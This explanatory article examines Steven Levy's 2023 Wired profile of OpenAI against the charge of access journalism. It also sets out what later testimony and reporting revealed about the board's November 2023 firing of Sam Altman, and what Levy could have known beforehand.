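# Steven Levy's 2023 Wired profile of OpenAI and the charge of access journalism

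## What was the profile, and what did it say about OpenAI?

"What OpenAI Really Wants" is a magazine profile of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, by the American technology journalist Steven Levy. Wired published it online on 5 September 2023 and put it on the cover of its October issue, which went on sale two weeks later. Levy spent time with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its staff, and wrote about what they were trying to build and how firmly they believed in it. Seventy-three days after the article appeared, OpenAI's board fired Altman, but he was back in the job within a week. That sequence makes the profile a useful test of an old complaint about technology reporting, that journalists who are given access to a company end up repeating the company's own story. The description of the article's contents below is based on interviews with Levy and other writers'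 discussion of it.

### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, one of its founders, had hoped it would be a counterweight to Google. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the company's definition of AGI to its April 2018 Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

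In a March 2019 announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff to build such systems, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. It created a new one, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

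The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and those directors could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI then had around 100 employees and thought it could do the most good by developing new technology rather than commercial products.

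By 2023 it had a product that people everywhere had heard of. Altman had "catapulted ChatGPT to global fame", as O'Brien (2023) put it in a report for the Associated Press. Microsoft, which had pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 restructuring, held a minority economic interest. The nonprofit board still sat on top of all this and could dismiss the chief executive. (It still does, under other names. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a body called the OpenAI Foundation has since October 2025 controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and can replace that corporation's directors at any time. Ordinary shares have taken the place of the capped returns.)

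### Levy and his access

Levy, Wired's editor at large, has covered computing for more than four decades. His first book on the subject, *Hackers* (1984), chronicled the early computer underground. He later wrote *In the Plex* (2011), about Google, and *Facebook: The Inside Story* (2020). In a 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, he recalled how easy it once was to get into tech companies. In 1984 he called Microsoft, said he was coming, and ended up in Bill Gates's office with no press officer in the room. Access was much more restricted by the time he wrote the Facebook book. When it came out, Levy said, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that no one would ever get such access again.

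Access journalism is reporting that depends on a subject's permission to enter, observe and interview. The subject can withhold that permission next time. Accountability reporting, usually seen as its opposite, checks powerful people's claims against documents and independent witnesses.

An essay in CJR simplifies the contrast further: access reporting tells readers what powerful people said, while accountability reporting tells them what those people did. Editor & Publisher, a newspaper trade magazine, defines access journalism more harshly, as reporting by journalists who care more about landing a source than about what the source tells them. The neutral definition is more useful here because the harsher one assumes the reporting is flawed, and whether closeness to OpenAI harmed Levy's reporting is in dispute.

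The best evidence of how close Levy got to OpenAI is an interview he gave to C_NCENTRATE, a subscription newsletter, in September 2023, shortly before the print issue came out. The interviewer, who plainly admires Levy, wrote that Levy had been spending a lot of time with the OpenAI team in San Francisco and with Altman, whom he had known for some time, and described the period as busy and stressful for Altman. Levy also gave his opinions on the world tour on which Altman met national leaders and software developers that year, but did not say whether he had gone along. They did not discuss how many days Levy spent at OpenAI or whether the company set any conditions. The profile itself mentions conversations in OpenAI's office café.

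Levy thought the tour had been of real value to OpenAI, though the interviewer had given him the chance to dismiss it as mere show. It let the company fix its place at the centre of the AI boom and put Altman in touch with hundreds of developers who might build products on OpenAI's models. Press coverage was mostly positive and the leaders were respectful. Governments had not yet worked out what to do about AI, and Levy thought this was exactly why it was useful for Altman to go and make his case. Levy saw clearly how the tour worked as publicity, but his profile may have served OpenAI in the same way. He told CJR that companies used to regard a Wired cover as "a big deal", and OpenAI got one that same autumn.

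Levy wrote warmly about Altman, describing him as someone who settled early on a vision of a better future through technology, pursued it single-mindedly, and was mature enough to sit through things that bored him for the sake of the mission.

### Believers

Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), a short recommendation of the article, presents it as the latest of Levy's many profiles of companies that might bring about a major technological shift. OpenAI had made generative AI available to anyone with a web browser and was now trying to persuade the world that it had not unleashed a final catastrophe.

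The passage Longreads reprinted is about GPT-1, the first of the language models that led to ChatGPT. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, and his collaborators trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, then refined it with questions and answers from the website Quora and passages from school exams. It had 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Levy thought the most dramatic result was that the model could do tasks it had seen no examples of, which researchers call "zero-shot" performance. Radford told him about a late night at the office spent thinking of things the model surely could not do. He would quickly write a test for each one and find that the model could more or less do it.

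It is a good anecdote, of the sort a reporter gets only by interviewing the person it happened to. It also has some bearing on safety, because it shows the builders learning what their system could do only after they had built it. Levy made the connection himself, writing that these unplanned abilities still baffled researchers and accounted for the queasiness many in the field felt about large language models.

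The same part of the story features Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and had been on the nonprofit's board in 2019. According to an admiring essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Levy described how Sutskever immediately saw the value of the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies every GPT model. The essay credits Levy with the first account its writer had seen in print of how it felt to discover GPT's power.

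The profile left the essay's writer, who had often criticised OpenAI and meant to continue, both more sympathetic and more uneasy. The writer admitted to never having truly understood OpenAI's researchers, and concluded that outside criticism could hardly reach people with such deep convictions. Critics of access journalism worry about roughly this effect on readers. But the essay also calls the researchers tragically detached from the rest of the world, and says the depth of their belief partly explains, but does not justify, the company's departures from its earlier commitments.

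The newsletter interviewer said that Levy's article mentions cults and believers and that such things often end badly in Silicon Valley, then asked what OpenAI was doing to avoid believing its own hype.

The interviewer was particularly struck by one sentence of the profile, which Levy had put in brackets. He wrote that any number of conversations in the office café would confirm that building AGI "seems to offer up more raw excitement" to the people working on it than making it safe does. OpenAI would surely not have picked this sentence for itself. It is weak evidence, because it gives a hedged impression from an unstated number of conversations, and it concerns what excited people rather than how the company spent its money or used its computers. Still, someone working from press releases could not have written it.

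### The safety case

An interviewer for C_NCENTRATE asked Levy whether a company like OpenAI could ever be ethical if its programmers simply wanted to push boundaries without thinking first. Levy disagreed with the premise. He said OpenAI's researchers did think about consequences and were putting a lot of effort into safety, which they believed was achievable, but that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, "gets their blood hot".

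Levy then explained how OpenAI hoped to manage the risk. From GPT-2 onward, the company had recognised that releasing its models without precautions might be a bad idea. In 2019 it at first held back the full version of GPT-2. It tested each new model more than the last and did more red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails. But OpenAI did not expect its guardrails to be perfect at the outset. Part of its plan was to let a great many people use the models and discover weaknesses that the company could then fix. Levy presented all this as what OpenAI believed, and added that there were no guarantees.

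The argument for wide release has some merit. If even Radford could not guess what GPT-1 would do, a few hundred testers will not anticipate everything that millions of users try with its successors. But the argument applies only to faults that are discovered in use and that engineers can then repair. Giving out dangerous instructions is one such fault, but escaping human control might not be, since it would be too late to repair a model after a catastrophe. A company with a hit product would also want to release it widely anyway. OpenAI may have been sincere, but readers cannot tell from its own explanation how much of the policy was caution and how much was business.

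Levy told the interviewer that some of the researchers themselves, at OpenAI and at other AI companies, thought there was a non-trivial chance that AGI "wipes us out", and had "decided unilaterally that it's worth the risk". He called this a paradox. He gave no names or numbers, so it is unclear how many researchers he meant. It is still remarkable that a journalist on friendly terms with the company reported this, especially that the researchers had decided "unilaterally", without the agreement of the people who would bear the risk.

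Levy said it was up to all of us to decide whether the risks and rewards called for drastic attempts to contain the technology or for regulation that struck a "super tricky balance" between constraint and innovation. He credited ChatGPT with pushing that conversation into the mainstream.

### What would count as AGI?

The interviewer also asked when people should start demanding specifics from Altman about AGI, since OpenAI did not seem to know if or when it would reach it. Levy replied that he had tried to push Altman on this and had put the answers in the story, and that Altman himself admitted they were vague.

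A good deal of money depended on what OpenAI counted as AGI, which its chief executive described only vaguely. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit's board had the power to determine when AGI had arrived, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would end at that point. In principle, a handful of directors could therefore cut off the company's main commercial partner. The columnist Matt Levine joked about this in 2023. In a passage that Willison quotes, he imagined the board handing investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity, while the investors wailed.

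The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI much more precisely. Under the agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This is far from the Charter's definition, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still earn its owner very little if competitors had one just as good. The Information got the figure from documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, not by asking Altman.

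OpenAI and Microsoft revised the clause in October 2025, agreeing that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft would keep a licence through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not name the AGI clause, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm's commentary, both take that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies. They are very likely right, because the licence and the payments now have fixed end dates, and a declaration of AGI no longer seems able to end either early.

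## Who says such reporting serves the company, and how does Levy answer?

Hardly anyone has publicly criticised the profile itself. The journalist Austin Carr wrote a short post on X hoping that Levy had not gone "full access reporter", but did not analyse the text, and no fuller critique along these lines seems to exist. Anyone making the case against the article therefore has to borrow from criticism of Levy's earlier work or of technology journalism as a whole, some of which fits Levy poorly. The term "access journalism" is also loose, and Editor & Publisher has wondered whether people who complain of it are just using it as a handy way to disparage the press.

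### Levy's earlier work

*Critical Reporting and Its Challenges*, from the Tow Center, a research group on digital journalism at Columbia University, observes that very few writers get privileged access inside technology companies, and that Levy "arguably maintains his close relationships" at Google because he is so optimistic about what technology can do. It gives no example of a story that he softened. A reporter can be honestly optimistic and get access as a result. The charge would be more serious if access had made Levy optimistic, or if he had held things back so that Google would invite him again, but the Tow Center alleges neither.

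Levy's Facebook book is better evidence of what he does with access. Its reviewer in Bloomberg Businessweek (2020) thought an impressive number of executives had clearly taken part in order to tell the company's side, and found so much corporate boilerplate in the book that it was hard to come away knowing more about Facebook's moral compass. But the reviewer also praised Levy for "calling balls and strikes" on the executives' revised version of their own history.

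Levy's book on Facebook included unflattering material about the company. He obtained a large part of a notebook that Mark Zuckerberg kept in 2006, which described "Dark Profiles", placeholder accounts for people who had never joined Facebook, built from data about them taken from friends who had. Levy confirmed that these profiles existed for a time. He portrayed Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, as a micromanager who screamed at subordinates and feigned nervousness so that journalists would ask softer questions. Sandberg wept during a two-hour interview with him, and the reviewer wondered how much of the anguish was an act. Levy got the interview through access, but the notebook is the sort of document that accountability reporters prize, so one book can contain both kinds of reporting.

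### Picking the reporter

Critics of the genre usually combine three arguments that don't depend on each other. They say that companies admit reporters they expect to be friendly, that those reporters repeat claims without checking them, and that interest in a leader's character crowds out interest in regulation.

Much of this criticism is aimed at Kara Swisher, a well-known Silicon Valley reporter, rather than at Levy. In The Nation's *Kara Swisher Shows the Flaws of Tech Journalism* (2024), an episode of Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Marx and the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. discuss how Swisher spent her career forwarding the industry's narratives. Ongweso had also reviewed Swisher's memoir, and complained in a passage reprinted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* that she emphasised "her affinity with the industry at nearly every turn". Extending the complaint to Levy would require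 separate evidence about him.

Karl Bode, a freelance technology reporter, made the argument about friendly reporters more generally when Marx interviewed him in spring 2026 for the episode *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*. He said chief executives pick a reporter because they know that person "won't really push them". The journalist Rose Eveleth had told the Tow Center much the same about Apple and Google. Eveleth thought both companies had learned to feed the reporters they liked as well as exclude the ones they didn't.

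Levy more or less agrees that companies choose which reporters get access. In May 2025 he told CJR that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had let him sit in on meetings and interview its chief executive several times because it thought this would be useful. He believed his "reputation for telling fair stories" helped, and said he always tells companies where he is going with a story. A company that looks for a fair reporter may really want a gentle one. Levy was not gentle with Facebook, and he has not interviewed Zuckerberg since his book about the company came out, although he says they exchanged friendly texts afterwards.

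But the argument could hold even if Levy was honest and tough on OpenAI. If ten honest reporters ask to visit a company and it admits the most hopeful of them, readers will get a hopeful picture even if every sentence is true. Showing that OpenAI did this in 2023 would require knowing who else had asked to spend time in its offices, whom it turned down, and what they had all written before. OpenAI may have a list of those requests, but it does not appear to be public.

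OpenAI does not seem to give access only to journalists it can count on to be friendly. After many users protested at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, it offered the newsletter Platformer an on-the-record dinner with Altman and other executives, even though the columnist's boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival, as the column discloses in its first lines. But OpenAI chose the timing, and it had a lot to explain that week.

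Bode and Levy agree that executives now often go to podcasters who ask nothing difficult. Levy mentioned one who asked Zuckerberg where he went to college. Levy's account of a story he wrote about Microsoft in 2024 suggests why an executive with that option might still let in a magazine reporter. The story was mostly about the company's success, but he also asked for interviews about its allegedly anticompetitive behaviour, and the article included things Microsoft would not have chosen. "The balance, I think, gives the whole package credibility," he said. He meant this as a point in his favour, but a critic could use it against him. Podcasters cannot provide that credibility, and a few unwelcome paragraphs may lead readers to trust the flattering ones more.

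### Repeating the claims

Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, limits his complaint about unchecked claims to articles that parrot an executive with "absolutely no context, correction, or challenge whatsoever". His examples include a TechRadar headline about Altman's prediction of superintelligence within the year. When Elon Musk said he would help pay the salaries of US airport security staff, Bode found several outlets that repeated the offer without mentioning Musk's earlier promises, including one to help Flint, Michigan, with its contaminated water.

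By that standard, the charge does not fit the profile. Levy pressed Altman on AGI and printed his vague answers, and he included the unflattering café remark about safety. Bode's examples are also short news items that a reporter could write from a desk.

In another essay, *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, Bode criticizes the technology press more broadly. He accuses it of treating Altman as a sage for years, and most access journalists of dismissing as cranks the directors who fired him. The second charge doesn't apply to Levy's article, which appeared more than ten weeks before coverage of the firing. The first comes closer to applying, given how warmly Levy spoke of Altman.

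A reporter can also attribute every claim correctly without testing any of them. Om Malik, who founded the technology news site GigaOm, gives an example in *Why Tech (&) Media is complicated* (2026). He recalls that Altman told an audience at Harvard in October 2024 that mixing advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that he saw ads as a last resort. ChatGPT began carrying ads in January 2026. Malik complains that hardly anyone compared the two, because that requires remembering what Altman said before, and the rewards go to whoever gets the next interview.

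Someone trying to prove this charge against the profile would have to identify which claims Levy had confirmed with a document or an independent witness, then compare the rest with what came out later. That would be easy for a public statement about advertising, but much harder for a claim such as OpenAI's that it tested each model more than the last, because the evidence is in internal records and in the memories of people who may not be free to talk.

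Reporters can also fail to check a story when the company's press office isn't involved. In an essay republished by Nieman Lab, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee criticises a Reuters story about OpenAI. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had written to the board warning that a discovery called Q* could "threaten humanity". Q* could solve grade-school maths problems. Reuters did not mention that OpenAI had published research that May on solving such problems in small steps, which would have helped readers judge how alarmed to be. OpenAI presumably had not invited Reuters to report on the letter, but the story still made its technology sound more important than the evidence warranted.

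### Character and regulation

The last of the three arguments comes from Kate Aronoff, a writer for The New Republic. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026), she argues that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. She was responding to what she called a media blitz, in which Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits.

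This argument applies to hostile profiles as well as friendly ones. Bode admires an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which drew on about 100 of his associates and portrayed him as a man who tells people whatever they want to hear. If Aronoff is right, that article's focus on character could distract readers from regulation just as much as an admiring profile could. Critics who want tougher profiles are therefore asking for something different from critics who want fewer of them.

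Altman's character is arguably a regulatory matter. Mother Jones (2026) read the New Yorker investigation alongside OpenAI's policy proposals and concluded that a leader's personal whims significantly influence where the industry and its regulation go next. This was especially true of OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit board had to judge whether it could trust him.

Aronoff's claim that attention to executives displaces attention to regulation is plausible but untested. Counting articles on each would be a start, but an experiment would be better. Researchers could give some readers a profile of Altman and others an article of the same length that covers an AI company but hardly mentions its leader, and then ask both groups what governments should do. The profile might well make readers more interested in regulation.

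### Levy's answer

CJR's interviewer told Levy that some journalists argue any coverage of these companies ends up promoting the companies' own narrative unless it is explicitly critical or exposes wrongdoing, and that people make this complaint about AI companies in particular. Levy drew mainly on his recent article about Anthropic in his reply, but it reads as an account of how he works in general.

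Levy first denied that AI was overhyped. He said this did not mean that everything about AI was good or that it posed no real dangers. But he did not need a press officer to tell him that large language models were a big deal, because anyone who used them could see them do things that computers could not do a few years earlier. This matters because Bode and Marx treat much of what AI companies claim as obvious nonsense, and a reporter who accepts a claim that turns out to be true has not been fooled. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that Levy has the stronger argument on this point.

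Levy also said that when a company gives him access, he gives it "a fair hearing", lets it tell its story, and talks to people outside, including critics. He does not set out to trash the company, and he sees no point in using the access to write a giant editorial against the sector. He wants to provide details about who these people are and how they work, so that critics can later cite what the company told him. Readers on any side of the AI debate could use what they wanted from the story to support their case. His "ironclad rule" is that what he finds inside a place is always more interesting than what he expected. When he began the Anthropic article, he did not know that Claude, the company's AI model, would become one of its themes, but it kept coming up in meetings.

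A record of what executives said can certainly help other journalists, but it may not help a reader who has no way to check it. Nieman Reports' *Access, Accountability Reporting and Silicon Valley* (2016), by Adrienne LaFrance, recalls that a favorable New Yorker profile of the founder of Theranos, a blood-testing company, prompted John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal to ask whether the technology worked as claimed. It didn't, and the reporting led to a federal criminal investigation. So the profile was useful in the way Levy describes, but only to an investigative reporter with the time and sources to pursue a suspicion. For everyone else, it may have been worse than nothing until Carreyrou's reporting appeared, because it gave a favorable account of a product that did not work.

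Ordinary readers can still get something from statements that need little checking. One kind is the evasion. A reader who cannot tell whether OpenAI's safety testing has improved can see that its chief executive gives vague answers about the very thing the company exists to build. Another is the admission that does the company no favours, like the café remark. People rarely invent those to make themselves look good. (The writer of The Algorithmic Bridge, whose reaction to the profile was so mixed, seems to have used it much as Levy would wish.)

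The defence is weakest for the remaining claims, which flatter the company. Levy's practice of consulting critics helps with some of them. An outside critic can dispute OpenAI's argument that wide release makes its models safer, but will usually know no more than the reader about how much testing took place.

### A fault of the system

Malik considers this a structural problem rather than "an ethical failure." He wrote first about podcasters, who need famous guests to build an audience and will lose them if they become known for unflattering questions. He then extended the point to a media system in which overworked young writers file three stories a day and have no time to learn a market before covering it.

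Levy, a veteran with the space of a cover story, is close to the opposite of the writer Malik describes. But he still needs companies to give him access, and that affects what gets covered as well as how. A former Business Week reporter who worked in Dallas in the early 1990s gave an example in a comment under Malik's essay. Exxon, then the world's most valuable company, did all it could to keep journalists away, while the computer makers Dell and Compaq were eager for press. The reporter found it easier to build a reputation on stories about internal power struggles at Dell and Compaq than on potentially more important stories about Exxon. A company can therefore get more coverage by being open, even if no individual story about it is soft.

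Lee argues in an essay for Nieman Lab that a reporter who has sold an editor on the next big thing has a reason not to ask too many sceptical questions, because the answers might kill the story. Forbes, Fortune and Inc. all put the founder of Theranos on their covers before The Wall Street Journal's investigation. Incentives can also push reporters towards negative stories. Lee criticises a Washington Post story about a surge in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot for leaving out how many miles the cars had driven with the system on, a figure needed to tell whether it makes them safer. Once companies like Google and Facebook had grown large, he argues, reporters began covering them as they cover oil and drug companies, mostly when they did something wrong. OpenAI in 2023 was between these stages, world-famous but still new enough for a magazine to introduce it to readers.

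The Pixel Envy blog post *Tech Journalism Has the Same Faults as Other Beats* draws a broader conclusion from Lee's essay than Lee did. It argues that thin stories built on press releases and simple narratives are common in all general journalism. If so, access to technology companies explains less of the weak coverage than critics of access suppose, though the coverage is still flawed.

### Who stands to gain

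Levy, who has written eight books, has a personal interest that conflicts with OpenAI's. He told CJR that he sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. He did not vote when the matter came before the council, because he writes about these companies. But he thinks AI developers should pay for the books they train on, which he called "arguably the most valuable tranche of content that exists".

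Wired's owner, Condé Nast, has its own commercial relationship with OpenAI. On 20 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a partnership to display articles from Condé Nast's magazines in ChatGPT and in a prototype search engine. According to Axios' *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast* (2024), the deal was to run for several years and neither company disclosed the terms. The announcement came almost a year after the profile, so the deal could have influenced the article only if talks were already under way, and there is no sign that they were. Levy did anticipate licensing deals in general, telling C_NCENTRATE in September 2023 that if courts or legislators restricted training data, OpenAI and others would "spend a fortune on licensing".

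The deal is more relevant to what Condé Nast's magazines have published since. It does not seem to have stopped them from criticizing OpenAI, since one of them, The New Yorker, published a highly damaging investigation of Altman. Wired has also grown more combative. In *No Fanboys Need Apply*, Greenwell (2026) describes a staff who see their job as holding powerful technology companies and people to account, and a magazine that gained more than 200,000 subscribers in a year. But the work Greenwell singles out concerned Musk and the federal government, so it is weaker evidence of how freely Wired covers OpenAI.

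The critics have financial interests too. Malik has worked as a venture capitalist, and Lee, who wants philanthropists to fund better technology journalism, sells a newsletter about AI. Marx asked for a hundred new paying supporters in the introduction to the Bode episode of Tech Won't Save Us. Listeners who pay to hear criticism of technology companies give a broadcaster a reason to keep criticizing them, much as the hope of another invitation gives a profile writer a reason to be kind.

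## What was happening inside OpenAI, and could the profile have shown it?

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to rehire Altman, and the board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a research division of their own. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men came back, according to Casey Newton's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (Platformer, 20 November 2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the firing, but he apologised and backed Altman's return. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman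 back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

Newton complained that the reason for the firing was as confusing on Monday as it had been on Friday. Sutskever had told staff the firing was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone. The chief operating officer ruled out malfeasance and safety as causes and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear also said the firing was not about any specific disagreement on safety. The directors said almost nothing, and Newton thought their silence made Altman the hero of the story.

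### What the directors had against Altman

Helen Toner, a director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, gave her first long interview about the firing in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". The directors had found out about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Toner repeated this under oath in 2026 and said she was used to the board not being informed, the Daily Journal reported.

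The ChatGPT example is famous but not especially strong. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Altman may not have thought the release worth telling the directors about. The conduct Toner alleged on safety is harder to excuse. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked.

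Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published more specific examples in March 2025. According to the summary *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name because that was the easiest way to start quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it.

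Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* describes Hagey's account of other complaints, which Murati made to Toner. Murati said that for weeks Altman had someone from human resources sit in on their one-on-one meetings, and stopped only when she agreed to keep certain things from the directors. He had also told her that a company lawyer considered a safety review unnecessary for one product. She asked the lawyer, who denied saying so.

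Toner had written a paper that annoyed Altman, and Altman told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, thought Toner should leave the board over it. McCauley had not said that. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, finds this the most damning complaint against him and thinks it alone was reason enough to fire him. Toner dates the episode to late October 2023, when the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman.

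### The memos

In a 2023 memo to the board, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). In May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission.

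Accounts differ on how long the memo took. Reuters reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence, which would mean he did most of the work before the profile came out. In an October 2025 deposition, however, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. In Hagey's chronology, he first approached Toner after the board had learned who owned the Startup Fund, which took it months to find out after a chance discovery in summer 2023. So he almost certainly wrote the 52-page memo in the autumn. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

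Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever said under oath that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, that he had not spoken to the lawyer in the safety-review story, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in that story, had gone through review. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

Murati later said in recorded testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, Futurism reported. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" and real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

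None of these witnesses is neutral. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he had a financial reason not to damage it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, and did not rule on their merits, so it never decided who was telling the truth.

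The New Yorker investigation that appeared a month before the trial drew on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, found many small episodes rather than one conclusive piece of evidence, as they explained in *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview about the article. Some episodes were trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player, then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. He said the claim was probably a joke. Others concerned safety, including allegations that he had deceived directors and executives about the testing a product required.

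The reporters also described an old proposal to have China, Russia and the United States bid against each other for AGI, which led some employees to threaten to quit. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Tech Brew summarises the article as a case that OpenAI systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. That is a much bigger charge than the board made in 2023.

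### What Altman and OpenAI say

Altman denies being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied "I believe so", and agreed that he had heard people call him a liar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He was more reflective with the New Yorker reporters, telling them he had long been a people pleaser and had changed over time.

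OpenAI's fullest account of the firing comes from a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary but not the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

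Altman's defenders can point to most of this. But WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original statement accurately described its reasons, so the charge that he was not "consistently candid" was not cover for another motive. The summary does not settle whether the directors were right about him. Trust is also harder to separate from safety than OpenAI suggests, because a director who cannot believe what the chief executive says about safety reviews cannot know whether the products are safe.

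### What anyone could have known by September

The profile went online on 5 September 2023. The table sorts the main facts by whether anyone inside OpenAI could have known them by then.

| Group | When | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the profile | OpenAI's early years | Executives consider setting world powers bidding for AGI | WNYC Studios |
| Before the profile | Before Amodei left | Amodei takes over 200 pages of notes | Tech Brew |
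| Before the profile | By November 2022 | Sutskever begins considering Altman's removal | Reuters |
| Before the profile | November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without telling the board | Fortune |
| Before the profile | Winter 2022 | Altman overstates the safety approvals for GPT-4 | *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* |
| Before the profile | Summer 2023 | A director stumbles on a problem with the Startup Fund | Al-Sibai |
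| After the profile | Late October 2023 | Altman tries to push Toner off the board | Toner; Mowshowitz |
| After the profile | Autumn 2023 | Sutskever approaches Toner and sends his memos | Al-Sibai; Sutskever's deposition |
| After the profile | 16 November 2023 | Four directors vote to fire Altman | Al-Sibai |
| Undated | | Altman tells Murati that lawyers have waived a safety review | Futurism |
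| Undated | | Altman brings human resources to Murati's meetings | Al-Sibai |
| Undated | | Altman misinforms directors about safety processes | Toner |
| Undated | | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India without approval | *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* |

The India test probably happened early, because Mowshowitz identifies the model with Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023. But it is not clear when the directors learned of the test, or when Toner discovered the truth about the GPT-4 approvals. A reporter in 2023 might have had no way to learn about something that happened in 2022 if the only people who knew about it wanted to keep it quiet.

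So Levy could not have reported the firing, the memos or the attempt to remove Toner. He could have reported some of the grievances behind them, but only if someone had told him, and the people who knew were unwilling to talk. Toner waited until May 2024, even though the directors' silence had badly hurt them during the crisis. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Sutskever appears in the profile, and by his own account he had been thinking about removing Altman for most of a year when it came out, but he seems unlikely to have confided in a magazine writer.

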